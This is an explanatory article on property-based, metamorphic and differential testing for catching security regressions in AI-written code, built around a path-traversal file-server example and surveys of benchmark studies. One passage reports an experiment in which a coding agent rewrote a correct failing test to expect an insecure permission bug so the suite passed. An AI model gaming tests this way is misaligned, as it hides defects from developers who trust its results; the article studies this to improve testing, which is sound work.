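# Testing methods for detecting safety regressions in AI-written code

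## What a safety regression is, and what a passing test suite shows

A safety regression is a change that makes a program permit something harmful, chiefly a breach of security, that it previously prevented. New features, bug fixes and refactoring that was meant to preserve the program's behaviour can all cause one. The programmer may be a person or an AI coding agent, which is a large language model with tools to read a codebase, edit its files, compile it and run its tests. Agents commonly work until the project's tests pass, and developers often accept the work on that evidence. But a test suite runs the program on a limited number of inputs, and an attacker can choose others. Property-based, metamorphic and differential testing run it on far more inputs, and use a rule or a comparison to decide whether it behaved safely.

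### Lost protections and missing ones

In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied language models repairing Terraform files, which describe cloud servers and storage. The models made up to five rounds of repairs, and a scanner ran a set of security checks after each round. Agyekum and Santos defined a security regression as a check that passes after one round and fails after the next, which a program can count.

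Regressions are harder to count than the definition suggests, because one check can apply to several resources. If a check for encryption passes for one storage bucket and fails for another, both before and after a repair, it appears among both the earlier passes and the later failures. An inclusive count then records a regression even though nothing changed. Agyekum and Santos found regressions in 13.8% of scenarios on the inclusive count, but only 3.3% when they counted only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere. They defend the lower figure, though it leaves out safety regressions such as a repair that removes encryption from one of two buckets. The true rate for those models is probably between the two figures.

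An omission is a protection that newly written code needed but never had. A tester can detect a regression by running the new code alongside an older version that rejected the harmful input. With an omission, there is no such version to compare against, so the tester needs another source for what the code should reject.

Published categories do not always match this distinction. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 170 AI-written patches that passed the available functional checks but were still insecure. They classed 48.2% as "omission", 30.6% as "introduction" (the repair added a vulnerability that the original code did not have) and 21.2% as "inadequacy" (the agent attempted a defence that an attacker could get round). Their "omission" is broader than the one used here, because in about half of those cases the agent left in place a dangerous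 call that was already in the code it received. "Introduction" comes closest to a safety regression. All the patches came from one older model, GPT-4o-mini, so the shares may not hold for current agents.

Much of the evidence on AI-written code measures how often models omit protections. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes existing security benchmarks as asking a model for a standalone application or a fix to an issue in a real codebase, then running pre-written exploits against the result. A standalone application has no earlier version that could have contained the protection. When the task is a fix to existing code, we can't tell from a successful exploit alone whether the earlier version would have resisted it. The same caution applies to *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), where the best model's code was both functional and secure on only 25% of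 450 tasks. That result measures how often agents supply a protection, and is only weak evidence of how often they remove an existing one.

Before-and-after studies measure regressions more directly. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) compares 2,528 files before and after AI-written changes, using Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for risky patterns. Security warnings appeared in 119 files and disappeared from 89. But a warning is weaker evidence of a vulnerability than a working attack, and most of these warnings concerned risky coding habits.

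Researchers also speak of regression in a model, meaning that a new version writes unsafe code more often than its predecessor did. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, had 32 models write 380,800 short programs and compared successive releases within seven model families. Newer models produced more secure code overall but did worse on particular flaws. In one task, earlier models searched for the caller's text literally, while the newest flagships of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated it as a regular expression, a search pattern that an attacker can write to keep the program busy for a very long time. Every program was new, so none had lost a protection, but the newer models left out protections against these flaws more often. From here on, "safety regression" means a change to code.

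### Tests, oracles and other tools

A fixed test suite is an unchanging set of inputs, each with its expected result. Functional tests check that a program does what its users want, and security tests check that it withstands an attack. For years the best-known coding benchmarks contained only functional tests. In *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) warned that this could lead developers to put function ahead of security when they train models. CWEval, the benchmark that Santos de Moura and colleagues used, records functional and security results separately. For each task, it also includes one solution that passes both kinds of test and another that passes only the functional tests, showing that code for that task can work and still be unsafe.

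A test oracle determines whether the behaviour seen in a test is right or wrong. In a fixed suite, the oracle is the expected result listed beside each input, but it can also be a program. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked AI-written network software and wrote a small checker for each security property. The checker reads the record of a run and counts the attack as successful if the attacker's data reached the output. All the methods that follow share the difficulty of finding an oracle for inputs that nobody has listed in advance.

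A vulnerability class is a kind of security flaw. Most classes have a number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that the non-profit MITRE maintains. Path traversal, in which a request reaches a file outside its permitted directory, is CWE-22. Log injection, in which an attacker forges log entries by inserting line breaks, is CWE-117.

Testers also have tools that need no list of expected results. Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs to find ones that make it crash. Testers often combine it with a sanitizer, instrumentation that stops the program when it makes a memory or arithmetic error, such as reading past the end of a buffer. This combination works well for C and C++, but it can miss a bug that makes a web server send the wrong file, because the bug causes neither a crash nor a memory error.

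A static analyser searches source code for suspect patterns without running it. It can flag safe code, and it misses unsafe code that matches none of its rules. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an early comparison on code written by GitHub Copilot. In that comparison, the analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, while people reading the same code found it in 73.84%.

### A file server with three tests

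The following example recurs throughout. A function serves files from the directory `/srv/files`, and the caller supplies the file name. An agent is asked to refactor the function, which means improving its internal structure without changing what it does. *RefactorAssist* (2026) reports that language models often make subtle errors in this task.

```python
ROOT = "/srv/files"

# Old version
def serve(name):
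    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(ROOT, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([ROOT, path]) != ROOT:
        raise PermissionError(name)
    return open(path, "rb").read()

# After the agent's refactor
def serve(name):
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(ROOT, name))
    if not path.startswith(ROOT):
        raise PermissionError(name)
    return open(path, "rb").read()
```

Both versions first work out which file the caller requested. `join` attaches the name to the root directory, and `realpath` resolves the result by following symbolic links (files that point to other files) and working out each `..`, which means "go up one directory". The versions then check the resolved path differently. The old one calls `commonpath`, which compares whole directory names to find the longest path that two paths share, and requires the result to be `/srv/files`. The new one checks only whether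 the resolved path begins with the text `/srv/files`.

The project has three tests. A request for `report.txt` must succeed, and requests for `../../etc/passwd` and `/etc/passwd` must fail. `/etc/passwd` lists the user accounts on a Unix machine and is a traditional target for this attack. No test covers the request in the last row of the table.

| Requested name | Resolved path | Path shared with `/srv/files` | Old version | New version |
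|---|---|---|---|---|
| `report.txt` | `/srv/files/report.txt` | `/srv/files` | accepts | accepts |
| `../../etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | `/` | refuses | refuses |
| `/etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | `/` | refuses | refuses |
| `../files-private/x` | `/srv/files-private/x` | `/srv` | refuses | accepts |

The name `report.txt` stays inside the directory, and either check lets it through. The name `../../etc/passwd` goes up two levels from `/srv/files` to the top of the file system and then down into `/etc`. The name `/etc/passwd` leads to the same file because it is an absolute path, and the documentation of Python's *os.path* explains that `join` discards everything before an absolute path, which here is `/srv/files`. Both attacks therefore reach the check as the same string, `/etc/passwd`. The three tests exercise the check on only two strings, and this one has only the opening slash in common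 with `/srv/files`.

The name `../files-private/x` resolves to `/srv/files-private/x`, which is in a neighbouring directory. The new version opens the file because this path begins with `/srv/files`. The two checks give different results for exactly those resolved paths that begin with `/srv/files` followed by a character other than a slash. A suite detects this regression only if one of its requests resolves to such a path, and none of the three does.

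The tests are not worthless. If the agent had deleted the check altogether, two of the three would have failed at once.

A reviewer could easily miss the mistake as well. CodeQL's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression* presents nearly the same check in JavaScript as an example of good code. That check is sound because its root, `/var/www/`, ends with a slash. CodeQL's *Partial path traversal vulnerability* documents a rule for the faulty form in Java, so a static analyser can catch this mistake in languages for which somebody has written the rule.

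### Why the tests miss it

Programmers have made the same mistake in widely used software. PyMdown Extensions is a set of add-ons for turning Markdown text into web pages, and one of them copies snippets from files in a permitted directory. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2999* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, traces the flaw to a change of 15 May 2023. The maintainers had recently fixed a path traversal vulnerability by strictly checking the file's directory. That check also blocked legitimate snippets in deeper subdirectories, so the change replaced it with `startswith(base)`. If the permitted directory was `/x/docs`, a document could then include `/x/docs_secret/leak.txt`.

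The flaw stayed in every release for three years, until an advisory dated 19 May 2026 (GitLab, *CVE-2026-46338*, 2026). By then the project had 737 tests, and the repair added one more, which requests a file from a neighbouring directory. Nothing in the advisory suggests that an AI wrote the faulty change. Python's package installer, pip, had a related flaw, announced in February 2026 (Larson, *Limited path traversal when installing wheel archives*, 2026). The repair replaced a character-by-character comparison of paths with `commonpath` (Larson, *File CVE-2026-1703.patch of Package python-pip.42577*, 2026).

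Functional tests miss such flaws because they check only a sample of the wanted behaviour. This works fairly well for ordinary use, since a program that serves `report.txt` will most likely serve `summary.txt` too, and ordinary users seldom make unusual requests. A security property, however, must hold for every input. For every name a caller can send, the file server must either refuse the request or return a file inside `/srv/files`. Three passing tests establish this for only three names, and an attacker will look for other names for which it fails.

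Li and colleagues asked models to write programs that reassemble network packets from fragments. Such a program must discard any packet whose fragments overlap, because attackers use overlaps to slip data past filters. Three programs by the model Kimi 2.6 passed every test visible to the agent, but 22 of the 25 attacks with a clear outcome succeeded against them. The programs sorted the fragments and joined them, which was all the tests required, since none contained an attack.

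The file server's suite includes attacks, but it misses the regression partly because its author wrote it before the change. People choose security tests by thinking of familiar attacks and ways the current code might break. While the code compares whole directory names, testing a neighbouring directory is no more useful than testing any other forbidden location. That test becomes critical only when somebody changes the code to compare text, after the suite has been written. Bug fixes carry the same risk as refactors. Agyekum and Santos cite an earlier study of 78 vulnerabilities at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which found that bug fixes had introduced them.

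A passing suite is even weaker evidence of safety if the agent can edit the tests. *The Memory Trap* (2026) includes an experiment in which a permission check gave unknown users administrator rights, although its documentation said they would be denied all permissions. A correct test failed because of this bug. The agent, running on the model Claude Opus 4.7, could not edit the faulty code. In two runs, it had a note from earlier work advising it to fix outdated tests and leave the code alone. Both times, it rewrote the test to expect that an unknown user may delete things, and the suite passed. In the two runs without the note, it left the test unchanged and reported the bug. Four runs are too few to show how often this happens, but they are reason enough to review changes to the tests before trusting the result.

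Adding `../files-private/x` to the suite would catch this mistake if anyone made it again, but would do little to catch other mistakes. Property-based testing takes a rule that must hold for every valid input and generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it. Here, the rule is that no name yields a file outside `/srv/files`. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as expected. For example, writing `./` in front of a relative name must not change whether the server accepts it. Differential testing runs two programs, such as the old file server and the new one, on the same inputs and examines every difference in behaviour.

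## Where AI-written code loses its protections without failing a test

Each of these methods takes work to set up, so a tester needs to know which code to try them on first. An agent can leave code unprotected when it writes new code and when it edits or repairs existing code. The risk also changes when a team switches models. Researchers have run experiments in all of these situations. Most count missing protections, and only a few can show that code had a protection and then lost it.

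### New code

The most detailed results on new code come from *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, which made 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Each vulnerability was used for three tasks. One removed only the affected functions from the project, another removed the whole files that contained them, and the third removed a larger part of the source code, usually no more than 8,000 lines. An agent had to write the missing code from a specification that described what the code should do but left out security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack on it succeeded. The benchmark kept only tasks whose tests could distinguish the vulnerable original from the fixed version.

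Six agents attempted every task once, without internet access. The joint pass rate in the table is the share of tasks on which an agent's code passed both the functional and the security tests. For four of the models, the researchers reran every task with one added sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Joint pass rate with the reminder |
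|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | not run |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | not run |

Of the six agents, Kimi-K3 had the highest functional pass rate but the lowest joint pass rate. A team that chose by functional score would have picked the agent that most often wrote working but vulnerable code. Even Claude Fable 5, which had the highest joint pass rate, wrote working but vulnerable code on 297 of the 450 tasks.

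These figures measure omissions, because the code that the agents replaced was already vulnerable. Somebody had already made a security mistake in every task, and the researchers favoured vulnerabilities with long fixes in large projects, so the figures can't be used to estimate what share of all AI-written code is insecure. Some failures may also have come from memory. Security experts who examined 120 failed attempts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's published code, including the vulnerability, which is less likely to happen in a private codebase. All six models came out in 2026, but rates like these can go out of date within months.

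The differences between kinds of flaw are more useful to a tester than the overall rates. This table combines the results of all six models.

| Family | Example of a flaw | Vulnerabilities | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | reading past the end of a buffer | 24 | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | serving a file from outside the permitted directory | 24 | 89.4% | 24.3% |
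| Injection | running a command hidden in a user's input | 40 | 86.4% | 23.9% |
| Deserialisation | creating any object that an uploaded file names | 7 | 96.8% | 19.0% |
| Access control | letting one user open another user's records | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | accepting malformed or oversized input | 16 | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | fetching a forbidden address on an attacker's behalf | 7 | 89.7% | 2.4% |
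| Information exposure | printing a password in a report | 8 | 88.2% | 0.7% |

The last two families, request forgery and information exposure, have few vulnerabilities. The agents wrote working, secure code in three of 126 attempts at the request forgery tasks and one of 144 attempts at the information exposure tasks. Rates also vary within a family. The agents avoided injection into operating system commands in about a third of attempts, but avoided code injection, in which an attacker's text runs as part of the program, in only 4.9%.

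The researchers explain this order by what a programmer has to know to write the protection. In one memory-safety task, the agents rewrote part of libheif, a library for reading image files. Some images refer to other images, and in a malformed file the list of references can be empty. Five of the six models handled the empty list, which is a normal part of writing a careful loop, although the specification didn't require it. GPT-5.6-Sol took the first item without checking that there was one, and its version crashed on the malformed images.

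Other protections depend on decisions that appear nowhere in the code. LocalAI, a program for running AI models on one's own computer, has a function that fetches a model's description from an address the user supplies. An address beginning with `file://` points to a file on the server's disk, and all six agents wrote code that would read any such file, including `/etc/passwd`. The official fix allows only files inside the models directory, much the same rule the file server needs.

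In an information exposure task, the agents had to define a few settings for syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. One of the settings holds a password. The agents all copied the style of the neighbouring settings, and the tool then printed the password in its reports. The official fix keeps the same settings but marks two of them as never to be printed. None of the agents noted that the value was a password, and a tester who looks only at the new code could easily overlook it too. Before a test can detect flaws like these, somebody has to decide which files, addresses and data are off limits.

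The one-sentence reminder raised the joint pass rate by 15 to 22 percentage points for three of the four models, but by only about one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The functional pass rate moved by no more than 3.2 points for any model. For the three models with larger gains, the joint rate reached about 50% on memory safety, path handling and deserialisation, but stayed very low on request forgery and information exposure. A reminder is therefore worth including, but it does not change which flaws a tester should look for first.

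Without the reminder, none of the six models produced working, secure code for 252 of the 450 tasks. Every task can be solved, because the official fix passes both sets of tests in each one. With the reminder, GPT-5.6-Sol must have solved at least ten of those 252, because it succeeded on about 208 tasks in total and only 198 had been solved by any model without it. Claude Fable 5 alone solved 113 of those 198 tasks and other models solved the rest, which suggests that a second model could catch some of what the first one misses.

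Task size did not reliably predict risk. When the task changed from filling in functions to rebuilding a larger part of the project, GPT-5.6-Sol's joint rate rose from 20.0% to 30.7%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 22.7% to 16.0%. The researchers suggest that the code around a missing function may lead an agent to reproduce the original vulnerable version. If so, small additions to old files deserve as much attention as new modules.

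An agent's own tests are also weak evidence that its code is safe. In one task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks and used them to find and fix a problem with corrupt archives, but none of them used a malicious archive. The service passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but all four attacks on it succeeded. It created whatever object the uploaded file named, so an attacker could make it write files on the server.

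### Edits to existing code

An edit can remove a protection the code already had. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied edits by starting agents at the point in a project's history where a human developer had introduced a vulnerability. They began with 4,993 memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects, each with an input that triggers it. They searched each project's history for the change that seemed to have introduced the flaw, then ran the input on three versions of the program. They kept a flaw only if the input triggered it just after the suspected change, but not just before that change or after the later fix. This left 254 flaws, which further checks reduced to 105 tasks from 41 projects.

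Each agent received the project as it stood before the faulty change and a description of what the developer had set out to build. Chen and colleagues ran the project's own tests on the agent's version and the developer's, and counted any difference in the results as a functional failure. They then tried the triggering input and used the static analyser Semgrep to look for new flaws elsewhere.

The best combination was the SWE-agent tool running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of its 105 changes, 49 (46.7%) would have passed the functional tests, but only 25 (23.8%) were also secure. The other 24 working changes either repeated the developer's flaw or set off a new Semgrep warning. The warnings are weaker evidence than the repeated flaws, because when Chen and colleagues examined 120 flagged programs by hand, they judged about half to be harmless and only 11.4% to be definitely vulnerable.

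This comes close to measuring regressions, because the triggering input did no harm to the version each agent started from. But that version was sometimes safe only because it lacked the new feature. For example, a malformed image can't crash a program that can't yet read that kind of image. If an agent adds the feature without a bounds check, the program becomes less safe even though the agent removed nothing. Running the old and new versions side by side would reveal the problem whether the agent removed a check or failed to add one. The study covers only memory flaws in C and C++, and its models date from 2025 or earlier.

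Developers also build up code through a series of requests. In *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) turned 792 single coding requests into 2,376 conversations of three requests each. In each conversation, the user adds features step by step, changes an earlier decision, or asks for a refactor. The final goal matches the original request, so the same functional and security tests apply to the final code. They tested 32 models and three agent tools. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4, which had the best average over the three kinds of conversation. The last column is the second column divided by the sum of the first two.

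| How the user asked | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 51.9% | 12.7% | 20% |
| Adding features | 30.8% | 14.7% | 32% |
| Changing earlier decisions | 41.7% | 13.5% | 24% |
| Refactoring | 47.7% | 11.1% | 19% |

Most of the fall in the joint rate comes from code that no longer works, which ordinary tests would catch. The last column shows the failures those tests would miss. Adding features and changing earlier decisions made working code more likely to be insecure, while refactoring did not. GPT-5 had a similar pattern, with rates of 17% for one request, 25% for adding features, 26% for changing decisions and 19% for refactoring. These results don't show that refactoring is safe in general, because the model in these conversations was refactoring code it had just written, which is very different from refactoring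 an old file with a subtle check in it.

The models had trouble keeping earlier requirements in force while they changed the code. When Rawal and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini three requests that built on one another by adding features, it scored 38.7%, compared with 56.8% on a single request. The length of the conversation doesn't explain the drop, because o4-mini scored 58% when two unrelated requests came before the real one.

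In one example, a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote a function that signs messages with SHA-256, a secure hashing algorithm. The user then asked it to let the caller choose the algorithm and to reject insecure choices, but the new version accepted them. The earlier code had no check for insecure algorithms because fixing the algorithm already prevented their use. When an edit lets the caller set a value that used to be fixed, a tester should try values that the old code could never have used.

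Rawal and colleagues also compared having a model rewrite the whole program with having it write a diff, which lists only the lines to change. They tested six models on conversations in which the user changes an earlier decision. With diffs, the joint pass rate fell for all six, by 2.2 points (OpenAI's o3) to 20.3 points (Qwen-2.5 Coder). But the share of programs that worked and were insecure rose by only 0.6 to 4.7 points. The rest of the drop came from code that failed its functional tests.

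Even that small effect may depend on the tools around the model. Rawal and colleagues also ran the models through Aider, an agent that applies edits to files. With o4-mini, the joint rate on the same kind of conversation was between 42.5% and 42.9% in all three formats they tried. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 19.7% in one diff format and about 41% when it used another or rewrote the whole file. In the low-scoring format, it often failed to produce edits that Aider could apply. So diffs are not reliably more dangerous than rewrites, and testers have no good reason to skip either.

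Rawal and colleagues tested only the final code, so they can't tell whether a missing protection had been there after the first or second request. Their results therefore mix regressions with protections that were never written. The models they tested are also old; the newest include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

### Repeated improvement and repair

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, measured losses more directly by starting from safe code. They used ten short C and Java programs, for tasks such as checking passwords and handling files, in which static analysers and an expert review had found no vulnerabilities. They asked GPT-4o to improve each program ten times in a row, with no human changes in between, and did this with each of four kinds of instruction. They then checked all 400 resulting versions for vulnerabilities, using static analysers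 and manual review.

The early versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities each, and the versions from the last three rounds averaged 6.2. The wording of the instruction mattered a lot.

| Instruction | Vulnerabilities found | Of which critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| Make it better | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

Some of these are clearly safety regressions. GPT-4o removed the bounds checks from a memory-management function in the first round, when asked to make it faster. In another program, a database function kept the user's input separate from the query, which prevents injection. GPT-4o dropped that separation in the second round, when asked only to improve the code, and by the fourth it was building queries by joining pieces of text. A bounds check takes time and makes a function longer, so removing it is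 one way to meet a request for faster or simpler code. Other vulnerabilities are omissions in features that GPT-4o added. It introduced flaws even when asked to improve security, often by replacing standard cryptographic functions with its own.

The experiment has serious limits. It used ten programs and one model that is now old, and it counted suspected flaws, not successful attacks. Shukla and colleagues don't report how many versions still worked, so some of those that lost protections might have failed a functional test. Other papers often quote their figure of a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. That figure appears in the abstract but not in the detailed results, so the counts in the table are a better guide.

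Agyekum and Santos followed repairs to Terraform files and found a regression in 3.3% to 13.8% of scenarios, the best direct measurement among these studies. They used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, and compared 4,440 pairs of successive versions. The code improved on average, with the share of security checks passed rising from 73.2% at the start to 83.4% after the fourth round. Earlier studies of such repairs could not have revealed a regression because they reported the best score reached so far, which can never go down.

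The main cause was restructuring. To fix one error, a model would add, remove or rename whole blocks of the configuration and fail to carry a security setting from an old block into the new one. This accounted for 68.4% of the rounds with a regression on the strict count, the one behind the 3.3% figure. Deleting a security setting outright accounted for only 8.2%. Rounds with a regression on the inclusive count changed an average of 140 lines, against 54 in the other rounds. The size of a change is therefore an easy way to decide what to test first, especially when the request was for a small fix.

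The choice of count also affects which protections appear most at risk. On the strict count, network settings made up 42.6% of the regressions, encryption 21.6% and access control 9.2%. On the inclusive count, access control came first, with 38.5%. Access rules usually apply to several resources at once, and the strict count misses a loss that affects only some of them, so the lower figure is not a reason to treat access control as safe.

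Later rounds restored 44.0% of the protections lost on the strict count, so testing only an intermediate version could flag a problem that the agent was about to fix. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three rounds, because the checks improve little after that. Shukla and colleagues also advise at most three rounds before a person reviews the code. Neither team tested the limit on real projects, and both used models that are now old. Agyekum and Santos also can't tell which of their two models wrote the code in about 40% of the repair sequences.

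Bai and colleagues studied single repairs by running seven agent tools on 150 Python tasks, which gave 1,030 usable results. In 252 of these, the code passed the functional checks but a static analyser or a risk score flagged signs of a vulnerability. A manual review confirmed 170, or about 17% of all the results. This percentage doesn't estimate how often repairs fail silently in general, because Bai and colleagues chose many of the tasks expecting them to reveal particular kinds of failure, and they reviewed only the flagged results. All the agents also ran on one older model, and only the 52 cases in which a repair introduced a new flaw resemble regressions.

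In one of the weak repairs, the agent tried to prevent path traversal by comparing paths as text, the same mistake as in the refactored file server. On average, attempted but inadequate defences had higher risk scores than missing ones. Inadequate defences are also harder to notice in a review, because the reviewer can see that a check exists. A tester should attack a new check at least as hard as a place with no check.

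Besides the repair itself, tools that divide the work among several agents produced configuration files, build scripts and tests, some of which contained new vulnerabilities. In ten cases, an agent wrote a password or a secret key directly into the code. Many of these tools include an agent that reviews the others' work, but in the three most common patterns of failure it let the flaw through. In one path traversal task, the planning agent did not call for restricting file names to a safe directory, the programming agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent approved the result after checking that it worked. Tests should cover every file that a change creates, and an agent's approval should not count as a security test.

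### A new model

A team can also lose protections without asking for any unusual change, when its agent switches to a different model. Santos de Moura and colleagues studied this with the functionality-security gap, which Cannavale and colleagues had introduced. The gap is the functional pass rate minus the joint pass rate. If 80% of a model's programs work and 50% both work and are secure, the gap is 30 percentage points. That 30% of programs pass their functional tests but fail a security test, so the gap directly measures what a functional test suite misses.

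A smaller gap between the functional and joint pass rates doesn't always mean a model writes safer code. In the results of *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, the gap is 66.0 points for Claude Fable 5 and 55.6 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced working, secure code less often. Its gap is smaller because more of its code didn't work. Dividing the gap by the functional pass rate gives the share of working programs that are insecure, which is 72% for Claude Fable 5 and 76% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The gap can also stay the same while a model improves. If the functional rate rises from 70% to 85% and the joint rate from 40% to 55%, the gap remains 30 points.

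Cannavale and colleagues had followed 12 models from the GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama families, and concluded that models were becoming smarter but not safer. Santos de Moura and colleagues reached a more hopeful result with their 32 models. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 short tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, and the tests covered 31 vulnerability classes. In every family, the newest models wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest. Every family also narrowed its gap significantly with one attempt per task, fifty attempts, or both, but none closed it. Google's newest models narrowed theirs significantly only with fifty attempts.

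An average over 31 classes can rise while the results for a few classes get worse. Besides the regular expression flaw described earlier, the newest Google and OpenAI models did worse than their predecessors on some memory and integer errors. These integer errors occur when a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it, which in C can lead to a buffer that is too small. Other weaknesses hardly changed, and most models still left code open to log injection and to HTTP response splitting, in which an attacker uses line breaks to add their own content to a web server's reply. After an upgrade, a tester therefore needs results for each vulnerability class, since a class that got worse may be the one that matters most to the project.

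Moving to a cheaper model can have a similar effect. When a family's compact model differed significantly from its large one, the compact model was almost always less secure. The difference has shrunk in recent releases, and Gemini 3.7 Flash matched the larger Gemini model. The programming language matters too. Most models had their highest rate of vulnerable code in C, and the same class of flaw could be rare in one language and common in another, so a team can't assume that results for Python hold for its C code.

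The study measured only omissions. It also tested models without the tools an agent would have, on tasks that each needed a single function. Its 119 tasks cover 31 classes of flaw, or about four per class. The 100 repetitions give a precise rate for those four tasks, but a team can't use that rate to predict how a new model will handle the same class of flaw in the team's own code.

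## Choosing how a test decides that behaviour is unsafe

A computer can quickly send the file server a million generated names, but something must then decide whether each response was safe. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed research on this difficulty, which it calls the test oracle problem, and found that researchers had made far more progress on generating inputs than on checking the results. Elaine Weyuker had described an extreme case in 1982, in which people write a program to find an answer they don't yet know and so can't list the expected results in advance.

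Security makes the problem harder. Functional requirements describe what a program should do, and users complain when it fails, but many security requirements are prohibitions, and often nobody writes them down. For example, the agents that rebuilt syft's settings had no instructions to keep the password out of its reports. A violation may also leave no trace in the program's output. The function `serve` returns a file's contents, which don't reveal where the file was, so a tester has to record which files the program opens, or put distinctive text in a forbidden file and search the responses for it.

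*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes two mistakes that an oracle can lead to. In a miss, the tester believes that a faulty program has passed. In a false alarm, the tester believes that a correct program has failed. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if every behaviour it accepts is correct, so it never misses a fault, and complete if it accepts every correct behaviour, so it never raises a false alarm. In general, an oracle cannot be both sound and complete.

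Testers measure these errors with two rates. The detection rate is the share of unsafe programs that a test flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe programs that it flags. Neither rate is enough to judge a test alone, since a test that flags every program has a perfect detection rate.

### The available oracles

| Oracle | What it needs | What it misses | What causes false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
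| Crash or sanitizer report | a program that the tester can run | harm that leaves the program running normally | deliberate stops, and crashes with another cause |
| Written rule | a statement of what must never happen, and a way to observe it | anything the rule leaves out | a rule stricter than the real requirement |
| Relation between runs | a known way in which two results must be related | faults that affect both runs alike | random or time-dependent output |
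| Old version | an earlier version that still runs | flaws that both versions share | intended changes |
| Reference version | another implementation that the tester trusts | mistakes that both implementations make | harmless differences, such as the wording of an error |
| Language model's verdict | a model and a description of what to look for | flaws the model doesn't recognise | safe code that looks risky |
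| Human reviewer | an expert's time | subtle flaws, and cases nobody has time to read | safe behaviour that the reviewer finds unfamiliar |

A crash is the easiest of these to use, because the tester needs to know almost nothing about the program's purpose, but crashes can be hard to interpret. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), agents had to write inputs that trigger known vulnerabilities, including 103 in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. GPT-5.5 caused a crash in 58 of these tasks, but only 49 of those crashes involved the intended flaw. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 42 and 23. An unrelated crash may still be worth fixing, but it does not show that a particular change removed a particular protection.

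A stricter oracle requires the input to crash the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. This oracle also makes mistakes. It would have rejected a valid attack in the benchmark that triggered the intended flaw in the Linux kernel, because a related bug still crashed the repaired kernel.

The old version is useful when nobody has written the requirements down. The old file server refuses `../files-private/x`, so comparing it with the new one reveals the regression even if the tester has never thought about neighbouring directories. Barr and colleagues point out that this assumes the old version behaved correctly. For three years, every release of PyMdown Extensions could include files from a neighbouring directory, so comparing any two of those releases would have shown no difference on this attack. Comparing the repaired release with the previous one would have raised an alarm, because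 the repaired release refused a request that the previous one accepted.

When a requirement changes, Barr and colleagues suggest using a new, written expectation for the inputs whose results should change, and the old version as the oracle for all others. Deciding which inputs belong to which group is difficult. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, had a language model do this for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. The model listed which behaviour should stay the same and which should change, then wrote tests to run on both versions. Fu and colleagues tried the method on 77 changes that had caused regressions and 77 with no known regression. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

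| Method | Regressions flagged (of 77) | Clean changes flagged (of 77) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, running both versions | 49 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reading the change only | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, given the same description and change | 32 | 13 |

Running both versions found far more regressions, but it also flagged 44% of the clean changes. Some of those flagged changes may have contained unnoticed regressions. The regressions were of every kind and few probably concerned security, so the rates may differ for lost protections.

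When there is no safe old version, a tester can compare the new code with a reference version instead. Davis and Weyuker proposed using a second program written independently by another team. AI models are a poor source of independent versions. All six agents that rebuilt LocalAI's download function wrote code that would read any file on the disk, so a tester who compared their versions, or took a majority vote, would have accepted the flaw. The official fix, or a well-established library that does the same job, is a better reference.

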